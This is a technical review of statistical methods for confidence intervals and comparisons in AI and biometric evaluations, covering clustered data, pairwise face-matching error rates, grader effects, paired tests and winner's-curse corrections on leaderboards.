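On small test sets, naive intervals contain the true accuracy too rarely even when the questions are independent. For a single model's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where n is the number of questions. It therefore calculates the standard error from each possible p instead of estimating it from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results.

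If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100% and the Bayesian interval from 83.9% to 99.9%, while the naive interval has zero width. The ordinary bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample of 20 correct answers scores 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for test sets with fewer than 100 items.

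Bowyer and colleagues then simulated small test sets with clusters of questions. Both the naive and the clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. The model gives each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy θ. The larger the parameter d, the closer the cluster accuracies tend to be to θ, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). To compute the interval, a program draws many pairs of θ and d from their assumed starting distributions, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

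This comparison favours the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the same starting distributions used in the model, so coverage averaged over those distributions is almost guaranteed to be correct. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with mismatched distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the standard intervals. But with few clusters, the data contain little information about d, so the width of the interval depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about d. A pilot would be a better basis for that assumption.

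Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered test sets. Survey statistics has one, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to text classifiers tested on several texts per person. It uses the Wilson formula but replaces n with

n* = (n/design effect) × (1.96/t)²,

where t is the multiplier for C − 1 degrees of freedom. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy, an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, and 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each. An interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. For 20 people, dividing by the design effect raised the coverage of a close relative of the Wilson interval, the Agresti–Coull interval, to 93.0%, and the t factor raised it to 94.7%. The cluster bootstrap stayed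 below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then resamples the texts of each chosen person. Each person's average already contains the random variation among their texts, so the second step counts that variation twice. With 30 texts per person, the excess is small and roughly offsets the underestimate of variation that comes from having few people. With three texts per person, it makes the intervals too wide.

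A perfect score leaves no variation from which to estimate a correlation, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere. If the 20 correct answers above came from five passages and a pilot estimated the correlation at 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective number of questions would be 10.5. The lower end of the Wilson interval would fall from 84% to 73%.

### Choosing the cluster

Many benchmarks' questions can be grouped in several ways. A GSM-Symbolic problem, for example, belongs to a template, an original question and a difficulty level. *GYROval* cites a principle from the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the way the sample was drawn determines the clusters, and that correlation within a group isn't enough to make it a cluster. Choosing the clusters is the same problem as choosing the sampling unit in retrieval.

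When groupings are nested, the evaluator should cluster by the largest unit that a new sample would replace. Up to three GSM-Symbolic templates come from one original question, so a claim about new questions requires clustering by original question. Clustering this way also accounts for correlation among templates, variants and repeated answers, but it leaves fewer clusters. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the 118 rules cover 16 types of equipment, so a claim about new types would rest on 16 clusters, one of which contains 58% of the benchmark's questions.

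Subjects and difficulty levels differ from sources because a new version of the benchmark would normally keep the same ones. Qiu uses MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with no known shared sources, to show why treating them as sources is a mistake. Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and level, and built each simulated test from 12 of the groups. The design effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would rise by a factor of 3.14, and it rose by 2.87. Widening the intervals improved their coverage from 58% to 95%. The tests varied because the groups differed in difficulty and each test had a different mix of them. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the naive intervals covered 99% of the time. The formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, so a good fit doesn't show that problems share a source.

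Qiu advises fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then computing the correlation within whatever still varies. On SWE-bench Verified, adjusting for task difficulty reduced the median correlation within repositories from 0.034 to 0.012. *Who Gets Named* found a similar pattern when comparing two sets of prompts. In one comparison, the design effect was 5.35 when calculated over both sets together and 3.83 when calculated within each set. The first figure was higher because it counted the difference between the sets as random variation among prompts.

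Treating subjects as clusters can have a large effect because each subject contains so many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this for the difference between two models' results on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and the largest, for one pair of models, was 31.5. These estimates are unstable because there are only 14 clusters. The design effect matters for claims about unseen subjects, but not for claims about new questions in the same 14 subjects.

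Some groupings cross instead of nesting. Every MGSM question appears in all ten languages, so each result belongs to both a question and a language. Miller clusters by question, which is right for generalizing to new questions in the same ten languages. A claim that also covers other languages would have to account for the difficulty shared by all 250 results in each language. Two-way clustering, a method from econometrics, does this by adding the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by language, then subtracting the naive variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. But with only ten languages, the variance clustered by language has all the problems of few clusters.

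## What happens when each result belongs to a pair of items?

Many other benchmarks are crossed, like MGSM. Face-matching tests score pairs of photographs, so a result can belong to two people. In document retrieval, each relevance score belongs to a query and a document. When several graders mark the same answers, each mark belongs to an answer and a grader. Two results are dependent if they share either item.

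Ordinary clustering doesn't work when each result belongs to a pair of items. The pair Ann–Ben shares a person with Ben–Cara, and Ben–Cara shares one with Cara–Dan, so a cluster that contained every dependent pair would soon contain the whole test set. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (Davezies, D'Haultfoeuille and Guyonvarch, 2019) proves central limit theorems for pairs drawn from one population, such as faces, and for pairs drawn from two, such as answers and graders. The remaining problem is to find the right standard error.

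### The variance of a false accept rate

In one-to-one face matching, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It computes an embedding for each photograph and accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. The false reject rate (FRR) is the probability that it rejects two photographs of the same person. The false accept rate (FAR) is the probability that it accepts photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold lowers the FRR and raises the FAR.

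*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) considers a test set with M photographs of each of G people, where the people are independent draws and the evaluator compares every pair of photographs. Each comparison used to compute the FRR involves only one person, so the clustered standard error works with people as the clusters.

For the FAR, let Yᵢⱼ be the share of the M² comparisons between persons i and j that the system wrongly accepts. The estimated FAR is the average of Yᵢⱼ over all N = G(G − 1)/2 pairs of people. Let v be the variance of one Yᵢⱼ, and let c be the covariance of two that share a person, such as Y₁₂ and Y₁₃. A pair shares person i with G − 2 other pairs and person j with another G − 2. It is independent of all the rest. Therefore

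Var(FAR estimate) = (1/N²)[Nv + 2N(G − 2)c] = 2v/(G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)c/(G(G − 1)).

The first term shrinks as 1/G², but the second is close to 4c/G. Hoeffding's formula gives the same result, because the estimate is a U-statistic with groups of two people. The table shows the effect for one photograph per person, a FAR of 1% and a correlation c/v of 0.01. Standard errors are in percentage points.

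| People | Pairs | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 625 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.028 | 0.093 | 11,400 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 123,800 |

Each tenfold increase in people gives about 100 times as many pairs, so the naive standard error falls by a factor of ten. The correct standard error falls by a factor of 4.3 and then 3.3, approaching the factor of √10 expected for an average over independent people. With 5,000 people, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of ten, even though the correlation is only 0.01.

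*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) calculates the number of equivalent independent pairs as p(1 − p)/Var, where p is the FAR, and cites Fogliato and colleagues for a floor of about G/2. The floor follows because v is the sum of a variance c from each of the two people and a remainder from their combination, so v is at least 2c and the correlation is at most ½. Substituting ½ into the variance formula gives exactly G/2. In that worst case, using all the comparisons estimates the FAR no more precisely than pairing off the people and comparing each person only once.

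When the FAR is close to zero, the covariance is usually small relative to v, so the equivalent number moves towards the full number of pairs. The naive formula is therefore less misleading for very rare errors, but its normal approximation is least accurate for them.

More photographs of the same people help only up to a point. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the variances on MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. For an FRR of 1%, they get intervals of the same width from about 820 people with five photographs each, 400 people with ten, or 300 people with 15. The totals are 4,100, 4,000 and 4,500 photographs, so going beyond ten per person requires more photographs in total for the same precision. The FRR has wider intervals than the FAR for the same test set, so it usually determines how many people an evaluator needs.

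### Six intervals for 50 people

Fogliato and colleagues compared six interval methods on simulated data with 50 people and five images each. They gave each person a random vector of 128 numbers, added independent noise for each image, and scaled the results to length one. The 50 people form 1,225 pairs with 25 image comparisons each, or 30,625 comparisons in all. They generated up to 1,000 of these datasets and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

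The naive Wilson interval treats the 30,625 comparisons as independent, and the adjusted version uses the variance derived above. The other four methods are bootstraps:

- The subsets bootstrap draws 50 people with replacement and includes every comparison that involves a drawn person, once for each draw.
- The two-level bootstrap does the same, then resamples the comparisons within each drawn person's set.
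- The vertex bootstrap draws 50 people with replacement and uses only the comparisons between drawn people. If the same person occurs twice, it fills in the overall FAR for the comparison of the two copies.
- The double-or-nothing bootstrap flips a coin to give each person a weight of 0 or 2, and weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights.

| Method | 95% interval at FAR 1% | 95% interval at FAR 0.1% |
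|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Subsets bootstrap | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | About right | Too wide |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | About right | Too wide |
| Adjusted Wilson | About right | About right |

The subsets bootstrap underestimates the variance because leaving a person out of a resample doesn't remove all of that person's comparisons. If Ann is left out, her comparisons with Ben still enter through Ben. The score changes only half as much as it would if she were fully removed, so the bootstrap variance is about c/G instead of 4c/G. In a large test set, the standard error is therefore half what it should be, and nominal 95% intervals cover the true FAR about 67% of the time. The second stage of the two-level bootstrap adds some variation from single comparisons but doesn't restore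 the missing covariance.

Vertex and double-or-nothing resampling remove a person from both sides of every comparison, which gives the right covariance term. But they count the other term, 2v/(G(G − 1)), about three times. This overcounting has little effect when the covariance term is much larger, but when false accepts are rare and the covariance is small, it can inflate the standard error by a factor of up to √3 (about 1.7).

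In simulations, the naive interval's coverage fell as the number of people in the test set grew from 5 to 100, because the covariance accounted for a growing share of the variance.

When the true FRR was 0.1%, all the bootstraps had coverage far below 95%. The 50 people provide only 500 same-person pairs, so the expected number of false rejections is 0.5. Many datasets contain none, and the bootstrap interval then has zero width, as it does for a perfect score.

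The results were similar for recordings of speakers, photographs of species and product reviews, with 50 speakers, species or products at a time. At a FAR of 1%, the adjusted Wilson, vertex and double-or-nothing intervals had roughly the right coverage, and the other three had far too little. On MORPH, even the adjusted Wilson interval sometimes had too little coverage. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people photographed on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, so they aren't independent draws. The researchers also had to estimate the "true" error rates from limited data.

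Biometrics papers have been slow to adopt these methods. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (2025) notes that many results in the field are error rates with no measure of uncertainty. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) gives intervals but computes them by resampling pairs, which it acknowledges can understate the variance because the same people appear in many pairs.

### The adjusted Wilson interval

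Fogliato and colleagues recommend the adjusted Wilson interval as the default. It replaces the number of comparisons with

N* = max{ p̂(1 − p̂)/V̂, G/2 },

where p̂ is the observed FAR, V̂ is its estimated variance, and G/2 is rounded down. With z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[ p̂ + z²/(2N*) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/N* + z²/(4N*²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N*).

To compute V̂, the evaluator estimates v from the squared deviations of the Yᵢⱼ from p̂, estimates c from the products of deviations for pairs that share a person, and substitutes both into the variance formula. A jackknife that deletes one person at a time gives the same answer after a correction. Without the correction, it counts the term in v twice, much as it double-counts pair effects in retrieval. But a face comparison involves at most two people, so the evaluator can calculate the excess exactly and subtract it.

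Suppose the system wrongly accepts 0.1% of the 30,625 comparisons. The naive Wilson interval is 0.07%–0.14%. If the dependence reduces N* to 5,000, the interval widens to 0.04%–0.23%. It extends further above 0.1% than below, as it should for a rare error.

The formula is undefined when there are no false accepts, because p̂(1 − p̂)/V̂ becomes 0/0. Using G/2 = 25 instead gives an upper limit of 13.3%, which is safe but almost useless for a system with error rates below 0.1%. A correlation estimated from other data would help too.

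### Answers and graders

With answers and graders, the two members of a pair come from different populations. The usual model for the mark that grader j gives to answer i is

Xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the quality of the answer, bⱼ is the leniency of the grader, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. *How Far Are We?* (2026) uses this model to measure agreement between raters of mathematical modelling reports. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) adds a third factor by having language models grade the same essays repeatedly.

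If a, b and ε are independent with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E², and each of n graders marks all m answers, the average mark has variance

σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n + σ_E²/(mn).

Suppose four graders each mark the same 500 answers, and the standard deviations are 30 points between answers, 3 between graders and 20 for the remaining variation. The variance of the mean score is 1.8 + 2.25 + 0.2 = 4.25, so the standard error is 2.06 points. Treating the 2,000 marks as independent would give 0.81. The graders differ much less from one another than the answers do, but they contribute more to the variance because there are only four of them. With these four graders, adding answers cannot bring the standard error below 1.5 points.

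If the claim concerns only these four graders, their leniency is fixed and the middle term disappears. The standard error is then 1.41 points. Averaging the four marks for each answer and applying the usual formula would give the same result.

### Resampling rows and columns

The marks form a table with answers as rows and graders as columns. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws rows and columns separately, each with replacement, and averages the marks in the cells where they meet. Owen (2007) studied it in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* for tables with many empty cells, such as film ratings, where most customers rate only a few films.

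Let N be the number of filled cells. Let ν_A be the average, over all filled cells, of the number of filled cells in the same row, counting the cell itself, and let ν_B be the same average for columns. Owen gives the following approximations for large tables.

| Method | N × variance |
|---|---|
| True value | ν_Aσ_A² + ν_Bσ_B² + σ_E² |
| Ordinary bootstrap of cells | σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_E² |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | (ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E² |

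In Netflix's release of 100 million film ratings, the averages are about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. If the three variance components were equal, the ordinary bootstrap would give a standard error 138 times too small, while the pigeonhole bootstrap would overestimate the variance by about 0.01%. In the worst case, with no differences between rows or between columns, the pigeonhole variance is three times too large. In *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, Owen and Eckles (2012) consider this far more acceptable than underestimating the variance by a factor of up to 56,200. They also extend the method to more factors by using independent random weights, such as double-or-nothing weights. With three factors, for example answers, graders and languages, the worst overestimate is a factor of seven.

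Owen's approximations assume many rows and many columns. With only four graders, the pigeonhole bootstrap captures only three quarters of the variance between graders, as does any bootstrap of four clusters. In the example above, its expected variance is 3.98 instead of 4.25, because this shortfall is slightly larger than the overcounting.

### Why no resampling scheme is exact

For a full table, an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean is

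s_A²/m + s_B²/n − s_E²/(mn),

where s_A² is the sample variance of the row averages, s_B² is that of the column averages, and s_E² estimates the residual variance σ_E². As in two-way clustering, the third term corrects for residual noise, which the first two both count. The pigeonhole bootstrap counts this noise twice as well, then adds a third copy by averaging resampled cells. This is where the factor of three comes from.

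The subtraction can make the estimate negative. For example, one grader might give two answers marks of 1 and 0, while a second grader gives them 0 and 1. Each answer and each grader then averages 0.5, so the first two terms are zero. The residual variance is 1, and the estimate is −0.25.

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, used this possibility to prove that no resampling scheme in a very broad class estimates the variance consistently. A bootstrap variance is never negative. If the random draws don't depend on the data, it is also a quadratic function of the data, meaning a sum of squares and products of the results. McCullagh showed that every consistent quadratic estimate is negative for some tables, so none of them can be a bootstrap variance.

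The variance can still be estimated despite this result. McCullagh recommends setting negative estimates of σ_A² and σ_B² to zero, which is accurate for large tables. Owen notes that subtracting twice the ordinary bootstrap variance from the pigeonhole variance removes the bias, but this difference can also be negative. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, report that two-way clustered intervals for regressions often perform poorly in finite samples, and propose jackknife methods to improve them.

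McCullagh also left open whether a scheme whose draws depend on the data could succeed. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, constructed one that is consistent for any fixed distribution, but proved that no method can be uniformly consistent, meaning that no single sample size is large enough for every distribution. This is because the average isn't always close to normal. If Xᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ and both factors have mean zero, no two cells are correlated, but the overall average is the product of the average of the aᵢ and the average of the bⱼ. In large samples it behaves like the product of two normal variables, which is not normal.

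### Queries and documents

Researchers in document retrieval usually resample only the queries. Soboroff (2014), in *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures*, computed intervals for systems submitted to eight shared evaluations, each with 50 to 150 search topics. For one system, mean average precision over 50 topics was 0.218, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.286. Across all the evaluations, average coverage was 94% to 95% for three of the four methods, including the ordinary interval based on Student's t distribution, and about 90% for the fourth, a bootstrap based on t statistics. Coverage was poor for some very weak systems that scored zero on most topics.

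Soboroff measured coverage by drawing new samples from each system's observed topic scores and checking whether the intervals contained the observed mean. The simulated topics were therefore independent, and the documents never changed. This test supports the intervals for new queries against the same collection but provides no evidence about new documents, although Soboroff describes the interval as covering repeated experiments with both topics and documents drawn from the same population.

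*Statistical Precision of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Cormack and Lynam, 2006) instead treats the documents as a sample from an infinite pool of similar ones. Its bootstrap model accurately predicted how well system results agreed between random halves of a document collection. This approach suits claims about how a system will perform on other collections of the same kind. An interval for new queries and new documents together, the last of the three targets in the opening section, must account for variation in both.

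Robertson (2007) argues in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness* that the selection of documents can matter even in a large collection, because a topic's score depends mainly on its relevant documents, and there may be only a handful. In a simulated population with 128 documents relevant to one topic, average precision was 0.138. In random samples that kept 32 of them, the mean score was 0.156 and the standard deviation 0.049. In samples that kept four, the mean was 0.238 and the standard deviation 0.173. Small samples of documents therefore make average precision noisy and too high. The errors may not cancel across topics, because all the topics share the same documents. Robertson calls this situation very hard to analyse.

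Robertson also shows that some measures have no meaningful value for an infinite collection. If a fixed share of documents is relevant, the chance of finding at least one relevant document in the top K approaches 100% as the collection grows. Recall@K has the same form, which is another reason to define its target for a stated collection size.

### Why leave-one-out retrieval is harder

In leave-one-out retrieval, as in face matching, both members of a pair come from the same set of items. The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples queries and gallery separately, so it would treat the same photograph as two unrelated draws, one as a query and one as a gallery item. A suitable scheme has to resample each item in both roles together, as the vertex bootstrap does.

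But a vertex bootstrap resample can pair an item with its own copy, and the method's fix for this doesn't work for retrieval. In face matching with 50 people, only about 2% of the pairs in a resample compare a person with their own copy, so replacing those results with the average changes little. In retrieval, a single copy in the gallery is enough to decide a query's result, and 63% of queries have one.

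Subtracting a single pair term, as in face matching, doesn't correct the jackknife for ranking. Whether a system accepts a photograph of Ann as a match for one of Ben depends only on those two photographs and the threshold, so adding Cara to the test set doesn't change it. A Recall@1 result also depends on the items that compete with the correct match, so the variance includes joint effects of three or more items.

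Fogliato and colleagues limit their recommendations to one-to-one matching and leave searches of a whole gallery to future work. An evaluator could apply their interval to a retrieval test set by treating each class as a person, choosing a distance threshold, and reporting how often the model accepts two images from different classes as a match. But the interval would be for the false accept rate, and two models with the same false accept rate can have very different Recall@1.

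## How should two systems be compared on the same dependent test set?

Evaluators often care more about which of two systems is better than about either system's score. When both are run on the same test set, a badly worded question or a blurred photograph tends to lower both scores. Separate intervals for the two scores don't account for this shared difficulty, so they can overlap even when the difference between the systems is clear.

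### Subtracting item by item

Let dᵢ be system A's result on item i minus system B's. The average d̄ is the difference between the two scores. If the items are independent,

Var(d̄) = (1/n)[Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)].

With two separate test sets, the covariance would be zero. With a shared one it is usually positive, and if the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to the correlation between the systems' results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller gives a reduction of one third for this case, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time then falls from Miller's 969 to 727.)

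Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 independent questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 250 |

A scores 72.0% (95% interval 69.2% to 74.8%) and B scores 69.0% (66.1% to 71.9%). Only the 90 questions on which the models disagree contribute to the 3.0-point difference. The variance of dᵢ is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error of d̄ is 0.94 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. The models' separate intervals overlap widely, and combining their standard errors as if the tests were separate would give a difference of 3.0 ± 4.0 points, which includes zero.

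Without pairing, the same precision would take about 4.7 times as many questions.

The gain is usually smaller on real benchmarks, but still large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* covers 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four tasks. An unpaired design would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the observed gaps with the same reliability.

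### The dependence that remains

Pairing removes only what the two systems have in common. Suppose each result is the sum of the system's average, the difficulty of the passage, the system's particular strength on that passage, and a remainder specific to the question. Subtraction cancels the difficulty of the passage but leaves the difference between the two systems' strengths on that passage. This difference is the same for every question about the passage, so the paired differences within a passage are still correlated.

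Miller therefore applies the clustered standard error to the differences:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_{i,c} − d̄) ]² ),

where the inner sum runs over the questions in cluster c.

Treating subjects as clusters can greatly increase the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. The fourth and fifth models on one MMLU-Pro ranking differ by 6.6 points, and if the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. But the gap comes mainly from certain subjects, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that with subjects as clusters it would take 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032. Of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten, the benchmark is too small to separate four by this standard if questions are treated as independent, and six if subjects are treated as clusters. Clustering by subject is appropriate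 only if the claim extends to new subjects.

### Two embedding models, two sets of neighbours

In leave-one-out retrieval, each model embeds the same photographs in its own space, with its own neighbours and hubs. A photograph might be the nearest neighbour of 50 queries under model A but of only one under model B. Replacing it could then change A's results on 50 other queries and B's on only one. B's one change can't cancel A's 50, so the differences between the models' scores on those 50 queries remain dependent.

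As with a single score, clustering the stored results by class misses the effect of one class on another's queries. The delete-one-class jackknife includes it if the evaluator applies it to the difference between the whole scores:

1. Search the full test set with each model, and compute the difference D between their scores.
2. Delete one class from the queries and the gallery of both models.
3. Recompute both scores on the remaining classes, and subtract them to get D₋c.
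4. Restore the class, and repeat for each of the C classes.
5. With D̄ as the average of the D₋c, compute SE = √( ((C − 1)/C) Σ (D₋c − D̄)² ).

The interval is D ± t × SE, where t is the multiplier for C − 1 degrees of freedom. Deleting the same class from both models' results at once preserves the covariance between their scores.

The earlier example with 100 equally large species shows why recomputing matters. Model A's adjusted values, which subtract the harm a species does to other species' queries from its own recall, were 90% for distinctive species and 30% for confusable ones. Suppose model B's recall is 3 points lower on every species, and the harm from a confusable species is 30 points instead of 20. B's adjusted values are then 87% and 17%. The differences between the models are 3 points on distinctive species and 13 on confusable ones, so their standard deviation across species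 is 5 points.

| Method | Standard error of the 3-point difference |
|---|---|
| Separate jackknife for each model, combined as if independent | 4.6 |
| Clustered formula on the stored differences | 0.0 |
| Jackknife on the difference between whole scores | 0.5 |

The clustered formula gives zero because the stored difference is the same for every species. The separate jackknives do not account for both models performing poorly on the same species.

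### Sign-flip tests

A permutation test is another way to judge a difference. If two systems are interchangeable on every item, each dᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. A program flips the signs at random many times and computes the mean each time. The p-value is the share of these means at least as far from zero as the observed one. Chandrahas implements this test item by item and, for up to 12 items, tries every pattern of signs instead of a random sample. In the example with 1,000 questions, the p-value is about 0.002.

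Independent flips give the mean a variance of Σ dᵢ²/n², which contains no products of different items. The test therefore makes the same assumption as the naive standard error, and it finds differences too often when items in a cluster are positively correlated. Flipping all the signs in a cluster together changes the variance to

(1/n²) Σ_c ( Σ_i d_{i,c} )²,

which includes the products within each cluster. When the true difference is zero, this is essentially the clustered variance.

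Suppose a test set has five passages with ten questions each. System A gets every question right on four passages and every question wrong on the fifth, and system B does the reverse. Flipping the two systems' results separately for each of the 50 questions gives a p-value of 0.00002. Flipping them for whole passages allows only 32 patterns, 12 of which are at least as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 0.375. With five clusters, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this loss of power as unavoidable but likely to be small in large datasets.

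*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) flips whole families of related tasks. Its benchmark has 136 software-deployment tasks in 14 families. Gemini-3.6-Flash completes 75.0% of the tasks and Claude-Sonnet-5 completes 72.8%, a difference with a p-value of 0.59. Gemini-3.6-Flash's lead over the smaller Flash-Lite has a p-value of 0.0015.

Whole-cluster flipping still requires independent clusters whose errors are symmetric around zero. When there are many clusters, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives another sufficient condition: the sum of the squared cluster shares, Σ n_c²/n², approaches zero. For C clusters of equal size, this sum is 1/C. In *DiagnosticIQ*, where one type of equipment accounts for 58% of the questions, the sum is at least 0.34.

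What is flipped also determines which claim the test can support. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares methods for choosing varied answers from pools of model outputs. In one comparison, flipping by pool found significant differences in recall, while flipping by question found none. Flipping by pool tests whether a result would recur with new pools for the same questions, and flipping by question tests whether it would hold for new questions. The paper treats flipping by question as the primary test.

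For leave-one-out retrieval, a jackknife interval for the difference between the two systems' scores is better than a test that flips the signs of the stored differences by whole class. Classes share a gallery, so their differences aren't independent even when each class is flipped as a unit. Swapping the two models' embeddings for one class and searching again wouldn't work either, because the distance between vectors from two different models is meaningless.

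### Comparing many systems

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good systems, so a table with many comparisons will often show a false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulates four equally good models, which form six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but it is lower because they share models and questions.

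The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and it reduced the rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. Both methods work under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. None of these methods corrects p-values that are wrong because of clustering.

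Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences between models are significant. Among six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differ significantly before correction and three after it. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps are 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would be significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so the tests are unpaired. He argues that paired tests could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. That is true if the questions are independent, but clustering could increase the number.

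### When the test set chooses the winner

An ordinary confidence interval is not valid for a model chosen by its score on the same test set, even if the standard error accounts for every dependence between items. Suppose a team tests 27 equally good variants of a model, with independent errors, and publishes the best score. On average, that score is about two standard errors too high. The usual 95% interval around it contains the true score only if no variant has an error above 1.96 standard errors. The probability of that is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

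In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. The site ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. They also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, so a developer could gain several places just by submitting a model twice and keeping the better score.

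Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that a Bonferroni correction gives a valid interval for the winner if the scores of all the candidates are available. For 27 candidates, the correction raises the standard-error multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 3.11. Zrnic and Fithian's own method gives a narrower interval when few candidates are close to the winner, but its coverage is an average over all the models that might have won. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, guarantee coverage for the particular model that did win, but their method requires some added randomness in choosing it.

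A simpler remedy is to choose the model on one set of items and score it on another. When items are dependent, each cluster has to stay entirely within one set, and in retrieval the two sets should have no classes in common.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of choosing prompts and scoring them on the same MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. After a random search, the winning prompt scored on average 3.06 points above the paper's reference value. Selection bias from reusing the questions accounts for roughly 0.8 of those points, since winners chosen on one half of the questions and scored on the other were still 2.25 points above the reference. Most of the gap arises because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, good or bad.

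### An audit of leaderboard claims

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. They audited 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Only three leads exceeded 1.645 paired standard errors, the one-sided 5% threshold for a single comparison. The other 391 were not significant even before correcting for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

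For the remaining three, the answer depends on how similar the variants are. The scores of near-copies rise and fall together, so trying many of them adds little to the best score. With 27 variants and a typical competitor, Yang and Chen put the threshold at 2.31 standard errors if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.86, and at 2.68 if the correlation is 0.56. The Bonferroni threshold, which assumes nothing about the correlation, is 2.90.

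They first resampled individual questions. They then repeated the analysis, resampling each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, one of the six benchmarks, as a whole block. The table gives each lead in standard errors and the correlation at which that lead would still hold with 27 variants.

| Claim | Lead, by item | Lead, by subject | Correlation needed, by item | Correlation needed, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
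| Rank 1 | 2.61 | 2.53 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Rank 2 | 3.26 | 3.18 | Any (passes Bonferroni) | Any (passes Bonferroni) |
| Rank 3 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 0.99 | Below the single-comparison threshold |

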